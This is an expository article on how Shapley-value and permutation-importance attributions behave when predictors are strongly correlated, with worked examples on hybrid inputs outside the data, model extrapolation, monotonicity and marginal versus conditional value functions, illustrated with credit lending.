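# Attributing model predictions when predictors are highly correlated: joint blocks, principal components and evaluations outside the data

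## What feature attributions compute, and the inputs they make up

Feature attribution methods explain a statistical or machine-learning model's predictions by giving each input variable a number, its attribution, for how much that variable contributed to a prediction. Analysts use these methods mostly on models whose formulas are too long to read, such as neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees.

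Credit decisions are a typical use of feature attribution. A lender in the United States that declines an application must give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. If the decision rests on a model's predicted probability of default, the lender has to work out which of the applicant's characteristics raised that probability. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2022) describes one way to do this and a difficulty with it. The calculation changes some of the applicant's values while holding the others fixed. When two variables move together in the data, changing only one produces a combination that no real applicant has, and the model's output for it may be of little use.

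### Models, predictors and reference points

A fitted model is a function f. Someone chooses its general form, and a computer adjusts its internal constants until its outputs agree as closely as possible with a table of past cases, the training data. Each row of the table is one case, such as a past customer, and each column is one variable. The variables that go into f are its predictors. Much of the literature calls them "features", hence the name "feature attribution".

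Two predictors are correlated when their values tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relation and 1 means every case lies exactly on a rising line. High correlations are common, which Nair and colleagues attribute partly to automated selection of predictors, because it tends to leave many predictors in the model. Credit data also often include several measures of the same underlying thing, such as a customer's average card balance and total balance.

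Attribution is easy for a linear model such as f(x1, x2) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2. Changing x1 changes the output by b1 times the size of the change, whatever x2 is, and that product is the natural attribution for x1. The analyst still has to choose where the change starts. This starting input is called the reference point, or baseline, and the input whose prediction needs explaining is called the explained case.

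The reference point can matter a lot. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as predictors and a reference point of all zeros. The explained person's gender gets an attribution of 0 or −10 depending on which gender is coded as zero, although both versions of the model give identical predictions for everyone. For lending, Nair and colleagues consider using a typical or favourable value of every predictor, such as the median, or the nearest input that the lender would have approved. They treat any of these as workable and leave the choice open.

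### The Shapley value

Most models are not simple sums. If x1 and x2 interact, meaning that part of the output cannot be split into a separate term for each, then the effect of changing x1 depends on the value of x2. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for choosing the value of x2, and the most popular rule comes from cooperative game theory.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's contribution is the extra profit when she joins those already there. Because this depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over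 all possible orders of arrival.

To carry this over to a model, the analyst treats the predictors as the players. Let K be the number of predictors, S any set of predictors that leaves out predictor k, s the number of predictors in S, and v(S) the output one ascribes to the model when only the predictors in S are known. The Shapley value of predictor k is

φk = Σ over all S of [ s! (K − s − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with k added) − v(S) ]

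The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the K! possible orderings of the predictors in which exactly the members of S come before k. The second bracket is what k adds when it joins S.

The formula leaves v open, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, call this value function often the most consequential modelling choice. A model with two predictors cannot run on only one, so v must specify how to fill in the other. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, proposed the simplest option and named it Baseline Shapley. It sets every unknown predictor to its value at the reference point. This version is attractive because the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the explained case and the output at the reference point, and because a predictor that does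 not appear in the model's formula always gets zero.

### Four corners of a rectangle

With two predictors the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand. Write the explained case as (a1, a2) and the reference point as (r1, r2). Only two sets S leave out predictor 1, namely the empty set and the set containing predictor 2, and the weight of each is ½. So

φ1 = ½ [ f(a1, r2) − f(r1, r2) ] + ½ [ f(a1, a2) − f(r1, a2) ]

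φ2 = ½ [ f(r1, a2) − f(r1, r2) ] + ½ [ f(a1, a2) − f(a1, r2) ]

The first bracket in φ1 is the effect of switching x1 from its reference value to its actual value while x2 is still at its reference value, and the second is the effect of the same switch after x2 has changed to its actual value. Nair and colleagues derive these expressions from first principles rather than game theory. They draw the explained case and the reference point as opposite corners of a rectangle and average over the two routes between them along its sides. The calculation needs the model's output at all four corners. Two corners are the explained case and the reference point. The other two, (a1, r2) and (r1, a2), each combine one actual value with one reference value, and Chen and colleagues call such an input a "hybrid sample".

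The hybrid inputs do more work in the result than their modest look suggests. Rearranging the first expression gives

φ1 = ½ [ f(a1, a2) − f(r1, r2) ] + ½ [ f(a1, r2) − f(r1, a2) ]

and φ2 is the same with a minus sign before the second half. The two real inputs fix the total, and the two hybrids alone fix how the predictors share it. Suppose the model's output is 10 at the explained case and 4 at the reference point, so that there are 6 units to share out. If the output is 7 at both hybrids, each predictor gets 3. If it is 9 at (a1, r2) and 5 at (r1, a2), the split becomes 5 and 1. If it is 10 and 2, the split is 7 and −1, and x2 now appears to have pulled the prediction down. Nothing about the predictions for the explained case or the reference point has changed across the three versions.

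### A running example

Whether this is a problem depends on whether the hybrids resemble anything in the data. Suppose two predictors, x1 and x2, each follow the standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.95. The explained case is (2, 2) and the reference point is (−1, −1). Both lie on the line x1 = x2, around which the data cluster. The hybrids are (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

The combination (2, −1) is very unusual, although 2 is somewhat high for x1 and −1 is ordinary for x2. Checking each column separately would therefore miss it. Among cases with x1 = 2, the values of x2 centre on 1.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so nearly all of them lie between 1.3 and 2.5. A value of −1 is more than nine standard deviations below 1.9.

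Ordinary distance from the middle of the data does not pick this up. Measured with a ruler on a plot, (2, −1) is closer to the centre (0, 0) than (2, 2) is. What is wanted is a distance that counts a step as long when it goes in a direction where the data hardly vary and as short when it goes in a direction where they vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, does this by dividing by the spread of the data in each direction. In the running example the two directions that matter are along the line x1 = x2 and across it. The sum x1 + x2 has a variance of 3.9, the difference x1 − x2 has a variance of only 0.1, and the squared distance from the centre is

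D² = (x1 + x2)² / 3.9 + (x1 − x2)² / 0.1

For the explained case (2, 2), this gives 16/3.9 + 0, or about 4.1, and for the reference point it gives about 1.0. For each of the hybrids, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), it gives 1/3.9 + 9/0.1, or about 90, almost all of it from the second term.

Whether a squared distance of 90 is large depends on how far out real cases lie. For normally distributed data with p predictors, squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, a standard result that *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) uses as a test of fit. With two predictors, the chance of a case at least as far out as D² is e raised to the power −D²/2, which is about 60% for the reference point, 13% for the explained case and 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the hybrid. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (2022) describes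 a common rule that flags a case as an outlier if its squared distance is above the 97.5th percentile, which is about 7.4 for two predictors. Real data are rarely exactly normal, so 10⁻²⁰ is not a literal probability, but it does mean that no training table of realistic size will have a row near (2, −1).

The correlation is responsible for all of this, as one can see by keeping the points where they are and varying it.

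| Correlation of x1 and x2 | D² of explained case (2, 2) | D² of reference point (−1, −1) | D² of hybrid (2, −1) | Chance of a real case as far out as the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 45.3 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.95 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 90.3 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With no correlation, the hybrid is an unremarkable input, less extreme than the explained case. It passes the outlier cutoff at a correlation of about 0.36, which many analysts would not consider high. But the hybrid is also extreme because (2, 2) and (−1, −1) are far apart. If the reference point had been (1.7, 1.7), the hybrid (2, 1.7) would have a squared distance of only 4.4 even at a correlation of 0.95, which is little cause for concern. A high correlation alone is therefore not enough to discredit an attribution, because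 the gap between the explained case and the reference point also matters. At a correlation of 0.95, though, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations is enough to put the hybrids past the cutoff.

The reference point can also be an invented input. Setting every predictor to its 75th percentile may produce a point that resembles no actual case. This does no harm for two predictors with a strong positive correlation, because a case high on one is usually high on the other. If their correlation were −0.95, the same point would have a squared distance of about 18.

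### More predictors, and more than one reference point

The number of corners doubles with each added predictor. Three predictors give a cube with eight corners, six of them hybrids, and K predictors give 2^K inputs, all but two of them hybrids. Nair and colleagues consider the computation manageable up to about 20 predictors, which means just over a million model runs.

A hybrid that swaps a predictor unrelated to the rest is usually as plausible as a real case. But any two correlated predictors take their values from different sources in exactly half of the corners, and with several correlated groups, few corners are sound. The credit model that Nair and colleagues use as an illustration has ten predictors in five groups, one of which contains a single predictor. Of its 1,024 corners, 32 keep every group whole.

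Many analysts draw the unknown values from the training data instead of choosing a single reference point. If they ignore the known values when drawing, the result is the marginal Shapley value. Chen and colleagues show that it equals the average of many Baseline Shapley values, one for each row that serves as a reference point. Averaging makes the answer depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it still includes the model's output at the hybrids that each row produces. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, warns that the marginal version frequently creates combinations that could never occur. Some hybrids will be harmless, and *RelShap* (2026), a paper on how to choose the filled-in values, acknowledges that a hybrid may be plausible by coincidence.

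Another variant draws each unknown predictor separately, so that even the filled-in values no longer fit together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that this makes the problem worse, but that the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest of those they saw. An explanation can therefore be easy to follow even when it relies on more invented inputs than the alternatives. Conditional Shapley values draw the unknown values only from cases that resemble the explained one, which avoids most hybrids but changes what the attribution means.

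### Shuffling a column

Shapley values as described so far explain one prediction. Permutation importance is a score for a predictor over a whole dataset, and it makes hybrids by a different route. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, trace the method to Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. The analyst first measures the model's error on a table of cases. Then she shuffles one column, so that every row keeps its other values but receives that predictor's value from some row picked at random, and measures the error again without refitting the model. In symbols, with L the error on a single case, yᵢ the true outcome in row i, xᵢ the row itself and xᵢ* the same row after the shuffle,

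importance = Σ over all rows i of [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

A predictor that the model relies on heavily should produce a large rise in error once its values are scrambled.

Shuffling a predictor breaks its link to the outcome, as intended, but also breaks its links to all the other predictors. A row that was (2, 1.9) may become (−1, 1.9). This is much like one of the hybrids in the Shapley calculation, except that the substituted value comes from another row instead of a reference point. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status leads to predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

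Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, plot 100 points drawn from two normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, before and after shuffling x1. The original points form a narrow diagonal band. The shuffled points spread over the whole square, and many land in the upper-left and lower-right corners, where there were no data. In the running example, where the correlation is 0.95, the average squared distance is 2 for real rows and about 20.5 for shuffled rows. About 56% of shuffled rows lie beyond the outlier cutoff of 7.4, compared with 2.5% of real rows. So in this setting the importance score depends mostly on how the model behaves at inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

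### The data envelope

Nair and colleagues call the region that the data cover the "data envelope". They write that when predictors are highly correlated, some of the values in the Shapley calculation may lie outside this region, where the fitted model is unreliable. Apley (2016) used a similar term earlier, in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, when he criticised partial dependence plots and referred to the "multivariate envelope of the training data". These plots show how a model's average output changes as one predictor is set to the same value in every row, which creates hybrids just as shuffling does. Zhu and Apley still use the term, while other authors use "off the data manifold" to mean much the same thing as outside the envelope.

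None of these authors draws an exact boundary, and there probably isn't one. How far a model remains usable beyond its data depends on the model and on how many rows lie near the edge. Apley grants that a simple formula of the correct form might extrapolate well, but a flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to. The outlier cutoff of 7.4 is a convenient substitute for a boundary in the running example because the data there are normal by construction. For data that form a curve or several separate clusters, a single ellipse around the centre would be a poor guide. The hybrid at 90 is so far out that the boundary's exact position doesn't matter.

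When two predictors, x1 and x2, are strongly correlated and there is a third, x3, Nair and colleagues propose treating the pair (x1, x2) as a single predictor. The two values then switch together between the explained case and the reference point, so the calculation never evaluates the model at (2, −1) or (−1, 2). They add that one could instead use principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the original predictors, or another dimension-reduction technique.

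## How fitted models behave outside the data

The harm from a hybrid such as (2, −1) depends on the model's output there. With no training rows nearby to constrain it, that output depends on the model's general form and on chance details of the fitting. Linear models, random forests and neural networks behave very differently at such points.

Suppose that in the running example the outcome averages about 4 for cases near (2, 2) and about −2 for cases near (−1, −1). Any model that predicts well will give roughly these values at the explained case and the reference point, leaving about 6 units to divide between x1 and x2. The split depends on the model's outputs at the two hybrids.

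### Linear models

A linear model follows the same straight-line pattern everywhere. Its output at (2, −1) is b0 + 2·b1 − b2, and if the true relationship is linear, this is right apart from the error in the estimated coefficients. The resulting error in the output grows with distance from the data. For a least-squares fit, the variance of the fitted value at a point is about σ²(1 + D²)/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of rows and D² the squared Mahalanobis distance. D² is about 4 at the explained case and 90 at the hybrid. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.07σ at the explained case and 0.30σ at the hybrid, which is larger but still tolerable.

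This calculation assumes that the formula holds, and adding interactions makes the formula much less reliable outside the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression that included the products of all 78 pairs of predictors to the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 predictors. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. But for one house, with an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the Shapley value of the predictor TAX was 448. The calculation had used hybrids for which the model predicted prices far outside the real range, in one case about −1,000. The linear model extrapolated worst of the three, which could not be seen from its test score.

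### Random forests

A regression tree divides the input space into rectangles, called leaves, by a series of cuts such as "x1 above 1.5". Its prediction anywhere in a leaf is the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows and usually with only a random subset of the predictors available at each cut. Its prediction is therefore a weighted average of observed outcomes, a result from earlier work that *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) reviews. This means a forest can never produce anything like the −1,000 above. Far from the data, its output levels off to a constant, as *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes for trees with constant leaves.

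The tree's output at (2, −1) depends on which training outcomes it averages. The leaves of a tree cover the whole space and each contains at least one training row, so the leaf that contains (2, −1) must stretch from that empty corner to the diagonal band where the data are. If the tree cut only on x1 to form the leaf, it may be a vertical strip such as x1 > 1.5, whose rows lie near (2, 2), and the output is about 4. If it cut only on x2, the leaf may be a horizontal strip such as x2 < −0.5, whose rows lie around (−1, −1), and the output is about −2. Leaves with cuts on both predictors can touch the band somewhere in between.

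As a simplification, suppose a fraction q of the trees predict at both hybrids by cutting on x1 and the rest by cutting on x2. The forest's output is then 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2 at (2, −1) and 4 − 6q at (−1, 2). Baseline Shapley gives φ1 = 6q and φ2 = 6(1 − q), so each predictor's attribution is proportional to the share of trees that cut on it. If x2 has no effect on the outcome but 30% of the trees cut on it, because x1 was not available at the split or because x2 did nearly as well in their resample, x2 gets 1.8 of the 6 units.

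Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism in a simulation where the outcome was x1 plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.05) and x2 was irrelevant. Both predictors were uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. They repeated the simulation 100 times, training a forest on 200 rows each time, and plotted the contours of the average forest, which are the lines along which its output is constant. Since only x1 matters, the contours should be vertical. They were roughly vertical within the region that the data enclosed but diagonal outside it. In ten example trees, the leaves in the two empty corners extended either horizontally or vertically back to the data, as in the strips above.

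This is enough to make the irrelevant x2 look important. If shuffling changes a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the true expected outcome is still 0.1. But the trees that split on x2 in that corner now return averages from the upper end of the data, close to 0.9, and the forest's error rises.

Nair and colleagues also object to using trees in lending because their output jumps. Two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cut, and the difference between their predicted probabilities of default doesn't shrink as the applicants become more alike. They doubt that a lender could explain this to an applicant, but accept that the jumps may be small when a model averages many trees.

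### Neural networks

A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple units. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The output of such a network is a surface made of many flat pieces joined at creases. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about how these networks behave beyond the data. The outermost pieces have no outer edge, so each continues indefinitely at a constant slope. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that the output becomes linear almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range, and that networks extrapolate well when the true relationship is itself linear.

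Rocha and colleagues note that this result requires sufficiently diverse training data. Data on a narrow diagonal band vary little in the direction across the band. In the running example, the difference x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 among real cases, but it is 3 at the hybrid (2, −1). If the network's slope in that direction is off by 1, its output is off by about 0.3 at a typical real case and by 3 at the hybrid. Ordinary noise in the outcomes can easily hide an error of 0.3.

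Results for ReLUs don't automatically carry over to other kinds of unit. For example, Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELUs, which are smoothed relatives of the ReLU, and found that it diverged from the truth on both sides, although a single GELU levels off on one side and keeps rising only on the other.

Hooker and Mentch found that, unlike forests, their neural networks went wrong outside the data mainly by giving inconsistent outputs from one network to the next. They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on the same kind of data as in the forest example, with the outcome equal to x1 plus noise. The standard deviation of the outputs across networks grew sharply away from the diagonal. They suspect an effect similar to the wild swings of a high-degree polynomial beyond the points it was fitted to. Even if the fluctuations average out over many networks, they raise permutation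 importance, because outputs that are too high and outputs that are too low both add to the squared error.

### Ten predictors with known coefficients

The main simulation of Hooker and Mentch shows how far this can distort a ranking. They generated outcomes from the formula

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

where each predictor is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the predictors were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting they generated 2,000 cases, fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the predictors by permutation importance. They report average ranks over 50 repetitions, although the caption of the relevant plot says 10.

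With no correlation, all three types of model ranked the predictors in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although its coefficient is 20% larger. The linear models' ranking did not change. An analyst who used the forest's ranking to drop the weakest predictors would tend to keep two near-duplicates and lose predictors that carry separate information.

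Their Theorem 1 explains why the least-squares models were not misled. Shuffling x1 changes a linear model's prediction for row i by b1 × (xᵢ1* − xᵢ1), where xᵢ1* is the value that the row receives. The terms for the other predictors cancel, so it makes no difference whether the new combination is plausible. The squared error also contains a cross term between this change and the row's original error, but in a least-squares fit these cross terms average to zero over all shuffles. What remains is

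expected importance of xj = 2 × bj² × Σ over all rows i of (xᵢj − x̄j)²

where x̄j is the average of xj. The correlation between predictors appears nowhere in the formula. A uniform predictor has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of about 0.167 per row, and a coefficient of 1.2 gives 0.24, whatever the other predictors do.

The theorem applies to the fitted coefficients but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. In the simulation, a linear model could estimate them accurately because the true relationship was linear and the noise was small. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the coefficient of x1 was only about 0.02. With noisier outcomes and fewer rows, a linear model could easily give x1 too much weight and x2 too little.

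Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, had proved a more general result for known functions. If the outcome is a sum of separate terms, one for each predictor, the permutation importance of a predictor is twice the variance of its own term. They nevertheless conclude that importance falls as correlation rises, because they fix each predictor's correlation with the outcome, and two predictors that overlap more then need smaller coefficients. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the importance of each falls from 0.50 to 0.13 as the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.95. This does not contradict Hooker and Mentch, who fix the coefficients, so that any rise in the ranking comes from the fitted model.

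Leaves that extend outside the data from the wrong end explain why an irrelevant predictor gains importance, but they don't fully explain why x1 and x2 both gain importance when they matter equally. Hooker and Mentch add that two predictors that move together produce a stronger joint signal along the diagonal. A tree that cuts only on x1 picks up nearly all of the effect of x2, so its output rises by about 1.9 for each unit of x1, where the true coefficient is 1. Trees then cut on x1 and x2 more often than on x3, x4 or x5, and shuffling either of the two worsens predictions more.

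More data helped only partly. A variant of the experiment lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5, and used sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation pushed x1 and x2 above the three stronger predictors. As the sample grew, this problem disappeared if the correlation was weak but only shrank if it was strong. Under strong correlation, the average rank of x1 and x2, counted from the least important, never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply 4.

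### A second run of the same test

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-predictor test in different software, again with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions, and got a different result for neural networks. At a correlation of 0.9, only the random forests gave x1 and x2 more importance than in the uncorrelated case. The scores from the neural networks and linear models stayed close to their uncorrelated values.

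The likely reason is that the networks fitted so well. Their mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so no model could have done better. They had in effect recovered the linear formula, which let them extrapolate correctly. The forests had a mean squared error of 0.12 and explained 85% of the variance, against 99% for the networks and the linear models. The finding about forests looks more reliable than the one about networks, because it follows from how trees work and appeared in both runs. Whether a network goes wrong at hybrids seems to depend on details of training that are hard to judge in advance. The second run is also weak evidence that networks are safe in general, because a linear relationship with hardly any noise is about the easiest case for them.

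The two papers also use different benchmarks. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a later version of the Hooker and Mentch paper that a journal published in 2021, separates two effects of shuffling. Shuffling ignores the link between x1 and x2 even when applied to the true function, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the analyst wants to know. Applying it to an estimated function adds error, because the estimate is poor where there are no data. Hooker and colleagues measure this added error, so their benchmark is the importance that shuffling gives for the true function, about 0.167 for x1 at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues instead use a score in which the replacement values stay plausible given the other predictors, which gives x1 only 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. By that standard, ordinary shuffling overstates the importance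 of x1 and x2 for all three types of model, including linear models that extrapolate perfectly.

### Models that agree on the data

Attributions can be arbitrary even when a model extrapolates smoothly and predicts well. Consider four linear models for the running example: x1 + x2, 2x1, 2x2 and 3x1 − x2. They give the same output on the line x1 = x2. The data lie close to that line, so the models give similar predictions for real cases, but their predictions differ widely at the hybrids.

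| Model | Output at (2, 2) | Output at (−1, −1) | Output at (2, −1) | Output at (−1, 2) | φ1 | φ2 | Mean squared difference from x1 + x2 on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2x1 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2x2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 3x1 − x2 | 4 | −2 | 7 | −5 | 9 | −3 | 0.4 |

The differences in the last column are small next to the variance of the outputs, which is about 4. If the true relationship is x1 + x2 and the outcome has noise with a variance of 4, the expected squared errors of the four models are 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.4. Many analysts would regard the first three as equally good, and with a few hundred rows a wrong one could well have the lowest measured error.

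There are infinitely many such models. Adding c × (x1 − x2) to any model changes nothing on the line x1 = x2, moves 3c units of attribution from x2 to x1, and changes predictions on real data by only 0.1c² in mean square. Moving a predictor's share from half to all of the 6 units therefore has a barely detectable effect on predictive accuracy. The two attributions still sum to 6 in every row of the table. The data determine what x1 and x2 contribute together but barely constrain how to divide it between them.

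*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the term "Rashomon set" for a collection of models that predict similarly on some set of inputs, and points out that these models may behave quite differently on other inputs. It also describes how someone could exploit this. A model can match a discriminatory model's predictions on realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so an explanation method that relies on unrealistic inputs will miss the discrimination.

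This can happen without bad intent. The models 2x1 and 2x2 are mirror images, and they predict equally well because x1 and x2 have the same distribution here and the same relationship with the outcome. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use this symmetry in *The Attribution Impossibility* to give a general proof that equally good models can rank two such predictors in opposite orders, which is why refitting a model can reverse an explanation.

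### What monotonicity buys

An analyst can limit a model's errors outside the data by restricting its shape during fitting. One option is to require the model to be monotone in a predictor, meaning that raising that predictor while holding the others fixed never moves the output in the wrong direction. Lenders often have good reason to require this. More missed payments, for example, should not lower the predicted probability of default.

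Suppose that the output never falls when x1 or x2 rises, and that the explained case is at least as high as the reference point on both. One can then get from the reference point to either hybrid, and from there to the explained case, by only ever raising predictors. The output cannot fall along the way, so

f(r1, r2) ≤ f(a1, r2) ≤ f(a1, a2)

and the same holds for f(r1, a2). In the running example both hybrid outputs must lie between −2 and 4. Each bracket in the Shapley formula is then zero or positive, so neither attribution can be negative, and since they add up to 6, neither can be more than 6. The argument works in the same way for any number of predictors, as long as the model is monotone in every predictor that changes and every change is in the harmful direction.

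A monotonicity constraint excludes 3x1 − x2, whose output falls as x2 rises, and it would exclude an output like the −1,000 in the housing example. But x1 + x2, 2x1 and 2x2 are all monotone, so every split of the attribution from 6/0 to 0/6 remains possible.

The guarantee can also easily fail if the explained case is higher than the reference point on x1 but lower on x2, because one hybrid then combines the two higher values and the other combines the two lower ones. For example, suppose the model is x1 + x2, the explained case is (1.2, 0.8) and the reference point is (0.8, 1.2). The output is 2 at both real inputs, but 2.4 and 1.6 at the hybrids. Even so, x1 cannot get a negative share, and x2 cannot get a positive one. Monotonicity must also hold at the hybrids, so checking it only at the training rows isn't enough. Nair and colleagues describe their fitting procedure as a loop that penalises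 violations, checks whether the property holds, and raises the penalty and refits if it does not.

Their credit model gives some evidence of how the restriction affects accuracy. They simulated 50,000 customers with ten predictors and fitted two neural networks, one unrestricted and one required to be monotone in six of the predictors: length of credit history, three measures of overdue accounts and two counts of credit inquiries. They compared the networks by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The unrestricted network had an AUC of 0.810 on the training data and 0.787 on the test data, and the monotone network had 0.807 and 0.797. This is one simulated dataset with a test set of 5,000, so the gap of 0.01 on the test data could be due to chance, but there is no sign that monotonicity made predictions on new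 data worse.

The other four predictors are two measures of debt and two measures of how much of the available credit a customer uses. Nair and colleagues had no subject-matter reason to make the model monotone in these, and the two measures in each pair are highly correlated. For an applicant who differs from the reference point on these predictors, the outputs at hybrids can still fall outside the range between the two real outputs.

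## Deciding whether to explain the model or the data

A model's output at a hybrid input can be close to arbitrary, but whether it is a mistake to evaluate the model outside the data depends on what the analyst wants to know. If she wants to know what the fitted function does with its inputs, its output at (2, −1) is relevant even if no such case ever occurs. If she wants to know how much each predictor reveals about the prediction, that output is irrelevant. Marginal Shapley values answer the first question and conditional Shapley values answer the second, and the two can differ greatly for the same prediction.

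### Two value functions

Let a be the explained case, a_S its values for the predictors in a set S, and X_rest the values of the remaining predictors, which vary from case to case. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(a_S, X_rest) ]

where E is an average over the data, taken without regard to the known values. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(a_S, X_rest) | X_S = a_S ]

and averages only over cases whose known predictors have the values a_S. When S is empty, both give the average prediction, so both kinds of Shapley value share out the gap between the explained prediction and the average one. They coincide if the predictors are independent, because a_S then carries no information about the rest. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

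For the model f = 2x1 at the case (2, 2), again with a correlation of 0.95, the prediction is 4 and the average prediction is 0. The attributions therefore sum to 4, compared with 6 when the baseline was (−1, −1).

| Known predictors | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 4 | 4 |
| x2 only | 0 | 3.8 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. The marginal version still averages over all values of x1, whose mean is 0. The conditional version averages over cases with x2 = 2, and in those x1 has a mean of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average output is 3.8. The marginal Shapley values are therefore

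φ1 = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 4

φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 0

and the conditional ones are

φ1 = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 3.8) = 2.1

φ2 = ½(3.8 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 1.9

So x2, which does not appear in the model, gets almost half the credit. But the marginal calculation relies heavily on implausible inputs. When it fixes x1 at 2 and draws x2 from the whole dataset, about 91% of the points lie beyond the outlier cutoff of 7.4, compared with about 7% when x2 comes from cases with x1 = 2. This does no harm here because f ignores x2, but it could if the model were a random forest fitted to the same data.

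### The case for explaining the function

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the widely used SHAP method in 2017 and defined it with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to compute, their software assumed independent predictors and so produced marginal values. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal value function in the first place. They warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

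Their argument uses the distinction in causal inference between observing a value and setting it. Observing x1 = 2 in a real case tells us that x2 is probably near 1.9. Setting the first input of a computer program to 2 does nothing to the second input. A fitted model is such a program. Its inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the real quantities that the inputs measure. In the notation of Judea Pearl, where do(·) means that someone sets a value,

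E[ f(X) | do(X_S = a_S) ] = E[ f(a_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. An analyst can use it without knowing whether x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1, or something else causes both.

This seems to me the main strength of the marginal side: the intervention is on the program, and anyone can carry it out.

The marginal calculation also matches situations that arise in practice. If a lender's data feed breaks and sends a wrong value for one predictor, the model will receive the same kind of hybrid input that the calculation uses, and its output will affect someone.

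Another objection to conditional values is that they can give credit to predictors the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues take two yes/no predictors that always agree and the model f = x1. The conditional values split the credit equally between x1 and x2. Sundararajan and Najmi had already found this problem, which violates a principle they call Dummy, that a predictor that never affects the model's output should get zero. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten predictors, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven.

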